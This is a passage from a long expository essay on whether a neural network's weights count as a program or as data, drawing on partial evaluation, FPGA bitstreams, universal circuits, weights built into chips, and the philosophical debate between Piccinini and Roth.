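With s = 1 the formula gives the sum of *a* and *b*, and with s = 0 it gives their product. The code performs the same six operations in the same order every time, yet s selects between adding and multiplying, just as 4 and 6 do in the bytecode. For files up to some fixed length, a programmer could write the whole virtual machine this way, by computing every possible result at each step and multiplying the unwanted ones by zero. It would be slow, but the bytecode would be as much a program as before.

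Weights could act as instructions even though the code that uses them always runs the same sequence of steps. Some researchers have deliberately trained networks to work this way, with a small set of added weights as the program. For an ordinary network, someone who thinks the weights are instructions has to show which weights select which operations.

### Fixing an input in advance

There is another way to argue that weights belong to a program, which is to build them into one. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is always possible. His *s-m-n theorem* concerns any program with m + n inputs. Given values for the first m, a mechanical procedure can turn the program into a new one that needs only the other n inputs and gives the same results. With one input of each kind, and S for the procedure, the theorem is

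S(p, c)⟨x⟩ = p⟨c, x⟩

The procedure can simply copy the program's text and add a line at the top that sets the first input to c. A computer can do this to any program.

Applied to inference code, the theorem guarantees that for every weight file there is a program that takes only x and computes the same function as the inference code with those weights. A trained network, architecture and weights together, can therefore always be written as a single program. But the theorem also guarantees a program for tripling, which multiplies x by the constant 3.

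Copying leaves all the work for later. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a reprint of a 1971 paper from the Japanese company Hitachi, described how to do some of it in advance. A *partial evaluator* carries out every step that depends only on the known inputs and leaves the rest of the program as it is. One of Futamura's examples is the function

f(x, y) = x·(x·x + x + y + 1) + y·y

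If x is 1 in the formula x·(x·x + x + 1 + y) + y·y, then x·x + x + 1 can be computed as 3 before y is known, leaving 1·(3 + y) + y·y. Each value of y then takes two multiplications and two additions instead of three and four. Preparing the shorter formula also takes time, so partial evaluation saves time overall only if the program runs for enough values of y.

Futamura's main idea was to apply this to interpreters. An interpreter has two inputs, a source program and that program's own input, and the source program is usually known first. If mix(p, c) is the output of a partial evaluator for a program p with its first input fixed at c, then:

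- mix(I, p) is a compiled version of p. It gives the same results as p but no longer needs the interpreter.
- mix(mix, I) is a compiler. It takes any program p in the interpreter's language and produces mix(I, p).
- mix(mix, mix) turns an interpreter into a compiler.

Computer scientists call these equations the *Futamura projections*. The 1971 paper contains only the first two. *The magic mix*, a set of teaching notes from Dartmouth College, has all three and states that the interpreter must be written in the language that the partial evaluator handles.

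Futamura considered the method "still in the conceptual stage", although a partial evaluator written in Lisp had already produced one small compiler. Sestoft and Sondergaard (2024), who worked on a self-applying partial evaluator at Copenhagen in the 1980s, credit Futamura as the first to consider applying a partial evaluator to itself. Truffle, a framework for building language interpreters in Java, uses the first projection. A developer writes an interpreter, and the system produces fast machine code by specialising that interpreter to the user's program.

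In the ideal case, as Futamura noted, the result no longer contains any of the interpreter's work of analysing the source program. With the small virtual machine above, the known input is the file of 16 numbers, which contains 14 instructions. Which operation comes next never depends on *a* or *b*, so a partial evaluator can do all 14 decoding steps in advance. Only the arithmetic remains:

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

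### The XOR network in one line

The inference code for the XOR network leads to the same formula. Replacing w[0] to w[7] with the eight weights gives this:

```python
def xor(a, b):
    h1 = max(0, 1*a + 1*b + 0)
    h2 = max(0, 1*a + 1*b + -1)
    return 1*h1 + -2*h2
```

Multiplying by 1 and adding 0 change nothing, so a partial evaluator can drop those steps. Moving h1 and h2 into the last line then leaves

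```python
def xor(a, b): return max(0, a + b) - 2*max(0, a + b - 1)
```

This version uses one multiplication instead of six, and four additions and subtractions instead of five. It has no weight file. Of the eight weights, only −1 and −2 still appear, as constants in the formula.

So the bytecode and the weights both end up as the same line of code. The bytecode was a program by any standard, so that line can't show whether the weights were one too. The work that partial evaluation removes is a better clue. For the virtual machine, it removes the 14 decoding steps, and it would do so for any valid file. For the network, it removes five multiplications and an addition, but only because the weights are exactly 1 and 0. Training rarely produces such values, and if the weights were 0.98 and 0.03 instead, every multiplication and addition would remain. An interpreter has to work out what its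 program means, which partial evaluation can do in advance, but inference code has hardly any work of this kind.

This clue gives the right result for the formula with s. If s is known to be 1, the product of *a* and *b* drops out and a + b is left, as one would expect if s were an instruction to add. So exact zeros in a weight file can remove whole operations, but a weight of 0.001 removes none, even though its effect on the output may be almost the same as a zero's.

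A partial evaluator could simplify the XOR function further, since *a* and *b* are always 0 or 1. It could try all four cases and replace the formula with a test of whether *a* and *b* differ, which programmers would recognise as XOR. Trying every case is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows more than 25 billion prompts of just two tokens.

### Weights in executables and chips

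Some software has a large model's weights built in. Mozilla's tool llamafile, released in 2023, combines a weight file and an inference engine into a single file that the user can start like any other program. This is close to what Futamura called the simplest partial evaluation, which only substitutes the known values and computes nothing in advance. The weights remain a block of numbers in the file, and the engine still loads them as operands.

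A compiler could instead write each weight into a separate instruction. For the smallest GPT-2, this would produce more than half a gigabyte of machine code, which would run much more slowly than a short loop that loads the weights. In *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993) give speed as the benefit of specialising a program, but little of a neural network's computation can be done in advance. A partial evaluator also cannot discard any of the experts in a model like Kimi K3, because the choice of experts depends on the input. When a branch depends on an unknown value, Futamura's method keeps the branch and processes both sides, so the specialised code would have to include every expert.

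In hardware, fixing a number in advance saves much more. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, which requires only wires. A circuit that triples its input can therefore compute 2x + x with one adder and no memory to hold the 3.

The Toronto company Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its circuits. Meta released this open-weight model, which has 8 billion weights, in 2024. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, describes a design where a single transistor both stores a weight and performs its multiplication. Taalas has not published how this works. The weights are stored in *mask ROM*, memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors and uses about 200 watts.

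Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times that of the best alternatives. Much of the gain comes from not moving weights between memory and arithmetic units. But the first version uses a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a graphics processor. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the chip cannot run any other model. For a new model, the factory has to change two of the chip's metal layers, and Taalas says it can go from a finished weight file to working cards in two months. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, and it plans to use the technology alongside its own graphics processors.

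The HC1 shows that the boundary between a machine and its input is a design choice. The same weights can be a file for general software or part of the circuits, and apart from rounding, the network computes the same function. So weights may be part of a program even if they come in a separate file. But building them into a circuit doesn't show that they were a program, since an engineer can also build in the number 3 or a wage rate. The boundary can also move the other way, as when a programmer compiles the one-line XOR function to bytecode and stores it as a file for a virtual machine.

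Fixing the weights in hardware also would not stop them from being a program if they were one before, just as ENIAC's instructions were still a program when they were in read-only memory. The HC1 does make the model harder to alter. On a graphics processor, people can replace all the weights by loading another file. On the HC1, they can still change what the model does to some extent by using a small writable memory for *adapters*, sets of extra weights that adjust a model. The adapter weights and the built-in weights have the same role in the chip's arithmetic, since both multiply the values that pass through the network.

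## Configuration and parameters: between program and data

Many files fall between plain data, such as a list of wage rates, and clear examples of programs, such as a Python script. People often call these files *configuration* because they choose among behaviours that a fixed system already allows. Some configuration files are much closer to programs than others.

### From settings files to plugboards

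The simplest case is a settings file. A text editor's settings file might have one line for light or dark display and another for text size. The editor's programmers wrote the code for both displays, and the file only picks one. AMD's *7 Series Bitstream Settings* (2025) lists settings of this kind for a family of chips, with each setting's name, default value, possible values and description. One of them, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, sets the cycle in which the chip makes its first valid read from external memory.

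Regression coefficients are numbers in a fixed formula. A statistician might predict house prices with

price = 40,000 + 2,500 × floor area + 8,000 × bedrooms

after choosing the three numbers to make the squared errors on past sales as small as possible, much as training does with weights. A lookup table stores results instead of a formula. A payroll program may read the tax on each wage from a table, so that a new table changes the tax without any change to the code.

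Users configured some early machines with plugboards and switches. The British General Post Office built one such machine, Colossus, in 1943 to help break German codes. Haigh and Priestley (2018) argue in *Colossus and Programmability* that it executed a program, because it carried out a series of operations automatically, but was not programmable, because the series was part of the machine's structure and users could not fundamentally change it. Users could very freely combine the logical conditions that it counted. Jack Good, who had worked with Colossus, later claimed that the right settings could almost have made it multiply, although one processing cycle was too short for this in practice.

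ENIAC's users also worked with cables and switches, but they could set up a new sequence of operations for each problem. In *What does "programmable" mean?*, a contributor to a historians' mailing list defines a computer as programmable if people can configure it to carry out an arbitrary sequence of operations. By that definition, plugging cables was programming on ENIAC but only configuration on Colossus.

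### A file that sets up a circuit

A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit engineers can change after manufacture. It has a grid of small logic cells connected by wires and switches. Each cell is a lookup table in hardware. A cell with two inputs holds four bits, and the inputs select which one it outputs. The bits 0, 1, 1, 0 make the cell an XOR gate, and 0, 0, 0, 1 make it an AND gate. The cells on AMD's chips have six inputs and therefore hold 64 bits. Other bits open and close the switches between cells.

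The file that contains all these bits is a *bitstream*. AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configuration* (2023) describes it as "application-specific configuration data", but also explains that software compiles an engineer's design into it, as a compiler does with source code. A bitstream's length depends on the chip, not the design. For the largest chip in the family, it is 447,337,216 bits, or about 56 megabytes. A network's weight file likewise has the same size whatever the network has learned to do. Possible designs vary widely. An engineer can even load a bitstream that turns the chip into a processor, which then fetches and executes its own instructions.

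Part of the bitstream file consists of ordinary instructions. *FPGA Bitstream Explained* describes a bitstream as a sequence of instructions and data for a simple control circuit on the chip. Project X-Ray's *Configuration*, from an effort to document the format, lists some of the steps, such as loading a starting address and then writing data there. The control circuit carries out these instructions once, as the chip starts up. After that, the logic cells all work at the same time, and nothing fetches further instructions from the bitstream.

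### Universal circuits

The theoretical counterpart of an FPGA is a *universal circuit*, a fixed circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. It takes an input x and a string of control bits p. For every circuit C of size n or less there must be a string p_C such that

UC(p_C, x) = C(x)

for every x. This is the equation for an interpreter, with a limit on the size of the programs.

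The simplest design is a lookup table. Aleksander (1966), in *Design of universal logic circuits*, studied circuits with n inputs that can perform any of the 2^(2^n) possible functions. A message on 2^n wires selects the function. A circuit with two inputs has 16 possible functions and needs four of these wires. A circuit with 30 inputs would need more than a billion, so a large universal circuit needs a different design.

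In 1976 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant found a much smaller universal circuit for simulating circuits with a limited number of gates. It contains universal gates, each of which can act as any two-input gate, and switches between them. One kind of switch passes two signals straight through or swaps them, and another passes on one of two signals. Control bits set the switches and each gate's operation, so that every intermediate result reaches the gate that uses it.

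Valiant's two versions need about 5n log n and 4.75n log n AND gates, with logarithms to base 2. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this to 3n log n in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*. Their design needs about 240 million gates to imitate a circuit of a million gates, and about 60 million of those are AND gates. The log n factor is unavoidable because the control bits must specify where each gate gets its inputs, and picking one of n places takes about log n bits.

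Cryptographers use universal circuits to keep a function secret. *Efficient and Scalable Universal Circuits* (Alhassan, Günther and colleagues, 2020) mentions a lender who wants to hide the rule for granting loans from applicants, who want to hide their finances from the lender. Existing methods let two people run a publicly known circuit on private inputs. If that circuit is universal, the lender's private input can be the rule itself, as a string of control bits. In the paper's words, a universal circuit turns any function into data "in the form of a program description".

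A neural network can be universal in the same way. The hidden unit max(0, 1 − a − b) is 1 when both inputs are 0 and is 0 otherwise. This is the NOR operation, and any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates alone. The unit max(0, a) passes a 0 or 1 on unchanged. If every unit in a stack of layers has a weight for each unit in the layer before, then weights of 1, −1 and 0 can make the stack imitate any logic circuit that fits into it, with a zero wherever two gates have no wire between them. The weights would select the function, as the control bits do. Training does not produce such tidy numbers, but a weight file for this network can select any function that those circuits compute.

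### The control-flow argument

*Control flow* is the order in which a program's steps run, including its branches and loops. In *Is an AI Model Software?* (2026), Ben Santora defines software as executable logic with control flow. A model file contains no conditions, loops or instructions, so Santora concludes that it is data. The weights "describe what values to use, not how to compute them". The inference code performs the same sequence of operations whatever the weights are, so on this view the code is the program, with the weights as its coefficients.

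Santora adds that a processor cannot run a weight file directly, and that changing the inference engine can change the speed and the numerical results while the file stays the same. These points do little to support the argument, because both are also true of a Python script, which Santora's definition counts as software. The argument therefore depends on the fixed sequence of operations.

The XOR code and a forward pass of GPT-2 both have a fixed sequence. Kimi K3 is less regular, because different weights could make the code pick a different 16 of the 896 experts. But the experts in a layer all have the same shape, so the code performs the same multiplications and additions with different numbers. The code could also run all 896 experts and multiply the results of the 880 it didn't pick by zero, which would give the same answer with 56 times as much expert arithmetic.

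The length of an answer also depends on the weights. A chat model's vocabulary includes a token that marks the end of an answer, and the code stops generating text when it picks that token. The weights determine the token's score, so they affect whether an answer takes ten forward passes or ten thousand. If the weights always gave this token by far the highest score, every answer would end at once, whereas if they always gave it the lowest, the code would normally keep generating text until it reached a length limit.

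So the operations that the inference code performs can depend on the weights. This alone doesn't make the weights a program, because ordinary data can control a loop too. In C, a piece of text ends with a zero byte, and the code that prints the text continues until it reaches that byte. A longer text makes the loop run for more steps, but nobody would call the text a program for that reason. In both cases the condition for stopping is in the code.

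### Programs without branches

A deeper problem with the control-flow argument is that a program does not need branches. The Z3, which Konrad Zuse built in Berlin between 1938 and 1941, read arithmetic operations from a punched tape and could not branch. Historians still usually regard it as programmable, as the mailing-list contributor noted. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* uses a small language without conditional statements, shows how to build conditionals from simpler steps, and proves that programs in this language can compute every finite function.

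Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, shows how to replace a branch with arithmetic. Suppose a program has several sections of code, and a number z in memory specifies which one should run. The rewritten program runs every section in turn but lets only section z change the memory. For each section it computes a number t, which is 0 in section z and 1 in the others, and it replaces a step such as a = b + c with

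a = a·t + (1 − t)·(b + c)

Here t has the same role as s in the formula that could add or multiply, so *a* changes only in section z.

The program can also compute t by arithmetic. For section i, it squares z − i to get d, then divides d by d − 0.001. The result is 0 if z equals i and slightly more than 1 otherwise. Adding and then subtracting 65,536 removes the excess, because the Z3's numbers have too few digits to keep it.

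Rojas argues that the Z3 could in principle imitate any Turing machine with a limited tape if the ends of the Z3's own tape were glued into a loop. The method is too slow for practical use. Rojas also points out that the Z3's hardware already branches when it multiplies and divides, and that the method uses these branches.

Dolan goes further in *mov is Turing-complete*, using a single kind of instruction from Intel and AMD processors, mov, which copies a value to or from memory. To find out whether two addresses are the same, Dolan's program writes 0 at one address and 1 at the other, and then reads the first. It finds 1 if the addresses are the same and 0 if they are not. It uses that result to pick one of two entries from a table. With these steps, and one jump that always goes back to the start, the program can imitate any Turing machine.

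Dolan's program is a counterexample to the control-flow argument. The processor carries out the same instructions in the same order on every round, whichever Turing machine the program is imitating. That machine's table of rules is in memory, and the mov instructions only read and copy its entries. Yet the table is a program for the imitated machine, like the standard description on the tape of Turing's universal machine.

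These programs also resemble a language model in how they stop, because each repeats a fixed sequence of steps until a computed value ends the loop. Rojas's loop ends when the value leads to the undefined operation 0/0, and Dolan's ends when it makes the processor read from an invalid address.

The XOR network also contains a branch, written as arithmetic. The unit h2 = max(0, a + b − 1) is above zero only if both inputs are 1. When it is, the output weight −2 subtracts 2 from the sum of the inputs. The bias −1 sets the condition, and the weight −2 sets the effect. Santora accepts something like this in a note added to the post, writing that weights can replace the if/else branches of ordinary software.

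In a network this small, the weights act only as parameters, like the threshold and rate in a tax table, because the inference code makes the comparison. In a large network, the result of one condition feeds into many others, and the weights determine how they combine. But the absence of branches doesn't show that weights are a program either, since the number 3 has no branches and isn't a program.

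### Four tests

The examples so far suggest four questions to ask about any stored item:

1. *Operations:* does the item select operations, or does it only supply operands? The philosopher Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, defines a program roughly as a list of instructions for a task on strings of digits. An instruction is itself a string of digits, but one that "affects a computer in a special way". A 4 in the small virtual machine's bytecode selects addition, while a wage rate is only a number to multiply.
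2. *Range:* how wide is the range of functions that the item can select? This separates the editor's light or dark display from the control bits of a universal circuit.
3. *Meaning:* do the parts of the item have separate meanings that people can state in terms of the task? The lines of a settings file do.
4. *Editing:* can someone change one part and predict the effect without trying it? A part can have a clear meaning and still fail this test, as when a programmer changes one well-understood line of a long program and something unrelated breaks.

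The table applies these tests to six kinds of item. The image is uncompressed, with a separate number for each point's colour.

| Item | Operations | Range | Meaning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients | Supply operands | Narrow: one form of formula | Yes: change in the result per unit of each input | Yes, exactly |
| Image file | Supplies operands | None: one picture, with no further input | Yes: the colour of each point | Yes, exactly |
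| Settings file | Selects among built-in operations and supplies some operands | Narrow: options that the programmers provided | Yes, usually documented | Mostly, though settings can interact |
| FPGA bitstream | Selects logic operations and connections, and supplies some data | Wide: any circuit that fits the chip | Yes for the hardware, but often undocumented | Possible for known bits, but engineers normally edit the design and recompile |
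| Bytecode | Selects operations and supplies some operands | Very wide: anything the virtual machine can compute | Yes: each code has a defined effect | Often in small places, but programmers normally edit the source code |
| Large model's weights | Supply operands, and help to choose experts in some models | Wide, within the limits of the architecture | Clear for the arithmetic, but mostly unknown for the task | Poor for single weights |

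### Where the tests disagree

The weights of a large model supply operands, as regression coefficients do, but the range of functions they can select from is closer to that of a bitstream. People therefore tend to call them data when they are interested in how the machine works, and a program when they are interested in what determines the model's behaviour. The range of functions alone can't settle which they are, because a plain lookup table can also have a wide range.

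The result of the operations test can depend on the level of description. In an FPGA cell that stores the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, the inputs determine which bit the cell outputs, so the bits are operands. One level up, the same bits select XOR from the 16 possible two-input gates. Some cells on AMD's chips can also serve as ordinary memory, and according to Project X-Ray, the same loading process defines the logic and sets the memories' initial contents. The weights of the hand-made NOR unit also have two descriptions. The processor multiplies by −1, but a person could say that the weights select a NOR gate. Applying this to trained weights requires a higher-level description of them, which researchers have found only for parts of some networks.

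Regression coefficients and images pass the tests of meaning and editing better than most programs do, and code can be obscure enough to fail both and still be a program. The tests therefore do not separate programs from data, though they do measure how well people can read and change an item, which matters for checking or correcting a model.

Of the other five items, the bitstream is the closest to a weight file. An automatic process produces each of them, and people rarely edit either by hand. At the lowest level, weights are easier to understand, because the architecture shows exactly where each one enters the arithmetic. Outsiders had to work out what many of the bits in AMD's format do, and Project X-Ray still lists parts of the mapping as not understood. At the next level up, the cells in an FPGA form adders and counters because an engineer's design called for them. FPGARelated notes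 that recovering a design from a bitstream is hard, although people have done it for some older chips. A trained network has no such design to recover, because no engineer wrote one.

The word "configuration" does not resolve the disagreement. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI describes a model's parameters as "weights or other configuration settings", but its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, mentions configuration options and weights as separate things.

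Part of the difficulty is that "already allows" has a narrow and a wide sense. A text editor already contains the code for a dark display, so its settings file only has to turn that display on. Carlini's short program for GPT-2 doesn't encode the English language, which comes from the weights. The program allows English only in the sense that the Python interpreter allows every script that anyone could write. If configuration means choosing among options that a programmer wrote, weights are more than configuration. If it also covers bitstreams and control bits, then weights are configuration, but so is a Python script.

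## Whether a neural network executes a program: the debate in philosophy

From the 1960s, many philosophers described the mind as the software of the brain. In the 1980s, researchers called *connectionists* began to explain thinking with artificial neural networks. If the brain works like such a network, the mind is literally software only if a network can execute a program, so philosophers argued about whether it can.

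### Three claims that conflict

Piccinini (2007), in *Connectionist Computation*, reduced the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Neural networks compute.
- Computing requires executing a program.
- Neural networks do not execute programs.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, and computer scientists study which functions networks can compute, as they do for other machines. Some philosophers still deny that networks compute. According to *How do Connectionist Networks Compute*, some of them argue that computing requires internal representations. Others think the mathematics of *dynamical systems*, which also describes pendulums and the weather, suits networks better.

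The link between computing and programs comes partly from mathematics. Piccinini (2007) explains in *Computing Mechanisms* that mathematicians define a computation as a series of strings of letters, each of which follows from the one before by an instruction from a list called a program. Philosophers had a further motive for linking the two. A computer can do many unrelated jobs because it can switch programs, and they hoped to explain the versatility of the mind in the same way. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a system computes only if internal representations of rules cause its steps. Robert Cummins also thought that computing requires executing a program, but only in the sense that the system follows the steps the program describes.

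The case against the view that neural networks execute programs is that inspecting a network reveals only units and connections of various strengths, with no list of instructions and no part that reads one.

An ordinary network does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition for computing. Cummins and Georg Schwarz concluded in 1991 that networks do execute programs, and Martin Roth defended this view in 2005. Piccinini denies that computing requires executing a program, so he accepts that networks compute without executing one.

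### The network that Roth examined

Roth's example was a network that turns the structure of a passive sentence into its meaning. It belongs to a type that cognitive scientists developed around 1990 to show how a network could handle grammar. Take the sentence "The door was locked by Ann", written as nested pairs without the "the":

(door, ((was, locked), (by, Ann)))

The meaning, in the order action, doer, thing affected, is (locked, (Ann, door)).

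A short program can do the conversion with three operations, close relatives of Lisp's CAR, CDR and CONS. *Left* gives the first half of a pair, *right* gives the second half, and *pair* joins two items:

meaning(s) = pair(right(left(right(s))), pair(right(right(right(s))), left(s)))

The program finds "locked" by taking the right half of the sentence, then the left half of that, then the right half of that. Taking the right half three times gives "Ann", and the left half of the sentence is "door".

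The network represents a structure as a list of numbers, one for each unit. The designers chose the representation so that each operation becomes a multiplication by a fixed block of weights. Multiplying by a block L gives the left half and multiplying by R gives the right half. To join x and y, the network multiplies x by a block P and y by a block Q, and adds the results. Replacing each operation in the program with its block, and reading each product from right to left, gives

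meaning(s) = (P·R·L·R + Q·(P·R·R·R + Q·L))·s

Everything inside the outer brackets is known before any sentence arrives, so the designers can multiply it out into a single block, W. The network then needs only one layer of weights. The program performs seven halvings and two joinings in a definite order, whereas the network multiplies the sentence by W once and never produces the intermediate result (was, locked).

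### Roth's case for a program without steps

Roth argued that executing a program essentially means preserving its *functional structure*, the way its operations depend on one another, including what would happen if something were different. Going through the program's steps in time, as people usually assume a machine does, is one way to do this. A network can do it geometrically, because each operation corresponds to a transformation of a space of activity patterns, and W combines these transformations.

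If a programmer changes the final *left* to *right* in the example, replacing the final L with R in the formula gives a new block of weights, and the network's output again matches the program's. Roth's dissertation, *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition* (2003), explains why structure matters and timing does not. Psychologists explain an ability by breaking it into simpler abilities, and the explanation lies in how these are arranged, whatever physical process realises the arrangement. The dissertation also sketches how a network might learn by executing a program, with one network storing knowledge while another carries out the learning procedure.

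One difficulty for Roth is that different programs can produce the same W. Joining x to another item and then taking the left half gives x back, so L·P changes nothing, and adding these two steps to a program leaves W the same. By Roth's criterion, the network would execute both the original program and the longer one, along with any number of still longer ones. Saying that the network executes a particular program then adds little to saying that it computes the same function. A network that kept L, R, P and Q in separate layers would support a stronger claim, because its layers would produce the intermediate results.

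On an ordinary computer, by contrast, an expert can recover the program that a processor is executing, instruction by instruction. Piccinini uses this fact to argue against any view that a system executes every program that describes it. Some cosmologists model galaxies with *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. On such a view, a galaxy would be executing the cosmologists' program and countless others that describe it equally well. Roth's criterion is stricter, since it requires the structure to hold up under changes, but it still implies that a system executes too many programs.

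### Computing without a program

Piccinini's own solution starts from machines that compute although no program controls them, such as many calculators and Turing's machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately, whose four rules are built in. Anyone who thinks that computing requires a program must either deny that these machines compute, which contradicts computer science, or say, with Cummins, that they execute programs because they follow steps that a program could describe. But the second answer can't explain why a machine with fixed rules does one job while a program-controlled computer can do almost any. *Morphological Computation* argues similarly that computing cannot require programmability, because ENIAC and neural networks obviously compute and neither had a program in the usual sense.

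Conversely, an automatic loom follows a program but does not compute, because it performs the same operations whatever yarn it receives.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini defines a computing machine as a machine whose purpose is to turn strings of digits into other strings by a rule that applies to every string and depends on what is in it. A *digit* here is a state of one of a finite number of types that the machine reliably tells apart, such as two voltages. Digestion doesn't meet the definition because the order in which someone eats hardly matters. Most neural networks do meet it because, although the values inside them can vary continuously, their inputs and outputs count only when they are close to certain standard values. A language model meets it easily, since its inputs are whole numbers that stand for tokens.

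Piccinini (2008), in *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, adds that an ordinary digital computer is a large network of logic gates, and therefore a special kind of neural network. So some neural networks do execute programs, and the claim that neural networks don't is about typical trained networks. Piccinini also thinks that brains may belong to another class of networks, which do not compute at all.

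### A program as a part of the machine

If executing a program is only one way of computing, something must distinguish it from the others. Piccinini explains the difference *mechanistically*, in terms of a machine's parts, what each part is for, and how they work together. In his account, instructions determine which of its basic operations a processor performs. Together they make up a program, which exists physically in the computer as a lasting state of some component, usually memory, and remains there when the computer is off. The program's purpose is to give the computer a particular ability, such as word processing.

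Cummins described programs as "abstract objects or play-by-play accounts" of what a system does, but later agreed, in a letter to Piccinini, that stored programs are causes.

The difference resembles the one between conforming to a rule and being governed by it. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, but no part of the stone contains the law. A clerk who looks up each step in a manual is governed by the manual, and would act differently if someone changed its instructions. The XOR network conforms to the rule "output 1 when exactly one input is 1", although that rule is not written anywhere in it. When a computer runs the network, stored instructions to multiply and add govern the processor.

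In *Do Universal Turing Machines Execute Programs?*, an exchange on a philosophy blog, a commenter who appears to be Corey Maley argued that a stored program governs an ordinary computer, whereas a Turing machine only acts in accordance with its table, and that neural networks are similar. Piccinini replied that both its table and the program on its tape govern a universal Turing machine, and he was happy to call all computation rule-governed.

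### Rewiring and loading

Piccinini's paper "Computers" (2008) distinguishes two ways of programming a machine. People can change how its parts connect, or they can leave the parts alone and feed it strings of digits that act as instructions. *Computing Mechanisms* calls machines programmed the second way *soft-programmable*.

ENIAC was programmable in both ways, first with cables and, after its conversion, with coded instructions. The Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC* describes how these instructions were stored in "function tables", banks of ten-position switches. Users still set the switches by hand, but the machine now read the positions as instructions.

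Piccinini posted a draft of "Computers" for comment in *What Exactly Is a Computer?*, and Eric Thomson asked whether training a network isn't at least analogous to loading a program. Thomson also suggested that a trained network implicitly carries out an instruction, such as to sort inputs into two classes. Piccinini accepted the analogy but thought the difference mattered more. A computer can store several programs and switch between them without changing its architecture, whereas a network needs retraining for each new computation, which he considered almost the same as needing a new network. On this view, training is closer to moving ENIAC's cables than to loading a program.

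### Two descriptions of the same model

Thomson and Piccinini discussed a network as a machine in its own right, made of units and connections. People who run a language model usually use a GPU that simulates such a machine, which changes the comparison.

When a neural network is viewed as an abstract machine, its weights are part of its structure, because they are the strengths of its connections. Training changes that structure, as rewiring does. Writers disagree about whether the machine's processing is algorithmic. *Typologies of Computation and Computational Models* (2013) treats the weights and connections as the representation of an algorithm. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* describes computers running deep networks as simulating processes that are not fundamentally algorithmic.

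On a GPU, the weights are stored strings. The operator can keep ten weight files on a disk and switch between them without changing the hardware or, if they share an architecture, the inference code. Piccinini's contrast with loading a program therefore does not apply here. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) lists what a digital computer needs to run a virtual machine, including a memory separate from the processors, addresses for the items in it, and a way of keeping track of which item to fetch next. The GPU uses this same equipment to handle weights.

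But a computer uses the same equipment for photographs and payrolls. On Piccinini's account, strings count as a program only if they also determine which operations the processor performs, and the instructions of the inference code do that. The weights meet only half of the account, in that they are a lasting state of a physical component and their purpose is to give the machine an ability.

The two accounts give these verdicts on the two descriptions:

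| What we describe | Piccinini's account | Roth's account |
|---|---|---|
| The network as a machine of units and connections | It computes without executing a program, and the weights are part of its structure | It executes a program if the weights preserve that program's functional structure |
| The GPU that simulates the network | It executes the inference code, which reads the weights as data | It executes the inference code, and also any program whose structure the simulated network preserves |

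So on Piccinini's account, the model executes a program if "the model" means the GPU at work, but not if it means the network. The program the GPU executes is the inference code, and the weights are not a program in either case.

In some hardware, replacing a neural network's weights means physically rewiring the chip. The Taalas HC1 has a language model's weights built into its circuits, so replacing the main weights requires new metal layers.

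*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) offers a way to count the weights as instructions. It describes learning a function as finding a program whose results approximate it, with the learner as programmer. A network with one layer is then a program with a single instruction, and the inner layers of a deep network are its instructions. Approximating a function is not enough to make weights a program, since the number 3 would then count as a program for tripling. The idea that each layer is an instruction is more substantial, since the inference code reads the layers in order and computes something different with each. But in a model whose layers all have the same form, the code repeats the same operations with different numbers, so each layer's weights are instructions only if multiplying by one block of weights counts as a different operation from multiplying by another.

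Piccinini's point that networks lack flexibility has also weakened since the 2000s. A user can now get a language model to translate a letter, write code or summarise a report by changing only the prompt. But if changing the prompt is like loading a program, then the prompt is the program and the weights are part of the machine that runs it.

### Which part is a choice of words

In the exchange about universal Turing machines, the commenter quoted with approval Piccinini's remark that what counts as program execution is "to some extent, a matter of stipulation". People can use the phrase for any process that preserves a program's structure, as Roth does, or restrict it to processors that respond to stored instructions, and measuring a network will not show which use is correct. A court that has to apply the words "program for a computer" must still choose between these uses.

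Other questions have answers that do not depend on the choice. Piccinini insists that a machine's parts, and what they do, are matters of fact. Engineers can test whether the state of one component determines which operation another performs, and whether they can replace the first component's contents without changing the rest of the machine. On a GPU, the inference code passes both tests. The weights can also be replaced, but they generally supply numbers for the operations and do not determine which operations are performed.

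Whether a machine goes through a program's steps is also a factual matter. In the same exchange, Ken Aizawa imagined a universal Turing machine altered so that, for one program, it finds the right answers by a different method from the program's own. If simulating a program means passing through a matching series of states, the altered machine does not simulate that program, even though its answers are always right. In Roth's similar example, a recording of the activity of the network with the single block W would show the sentence and then its meaning, with no stage in between.

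This test is much harder to apply to a trained language model. The designers of Roth's network started with the program and calculated the weights from it. Training produces weights without such a program, so anyone who claims that a language model executes one has to specify the program and then find its intermediate results in the activity of the units.

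## Programs deliberately written into weights

Some networks hold a known program because someone wrote the program and then converted it into weights. These networks prove that weights can hold a program and show what a program looks like in that form, which helps when judging trained weights.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

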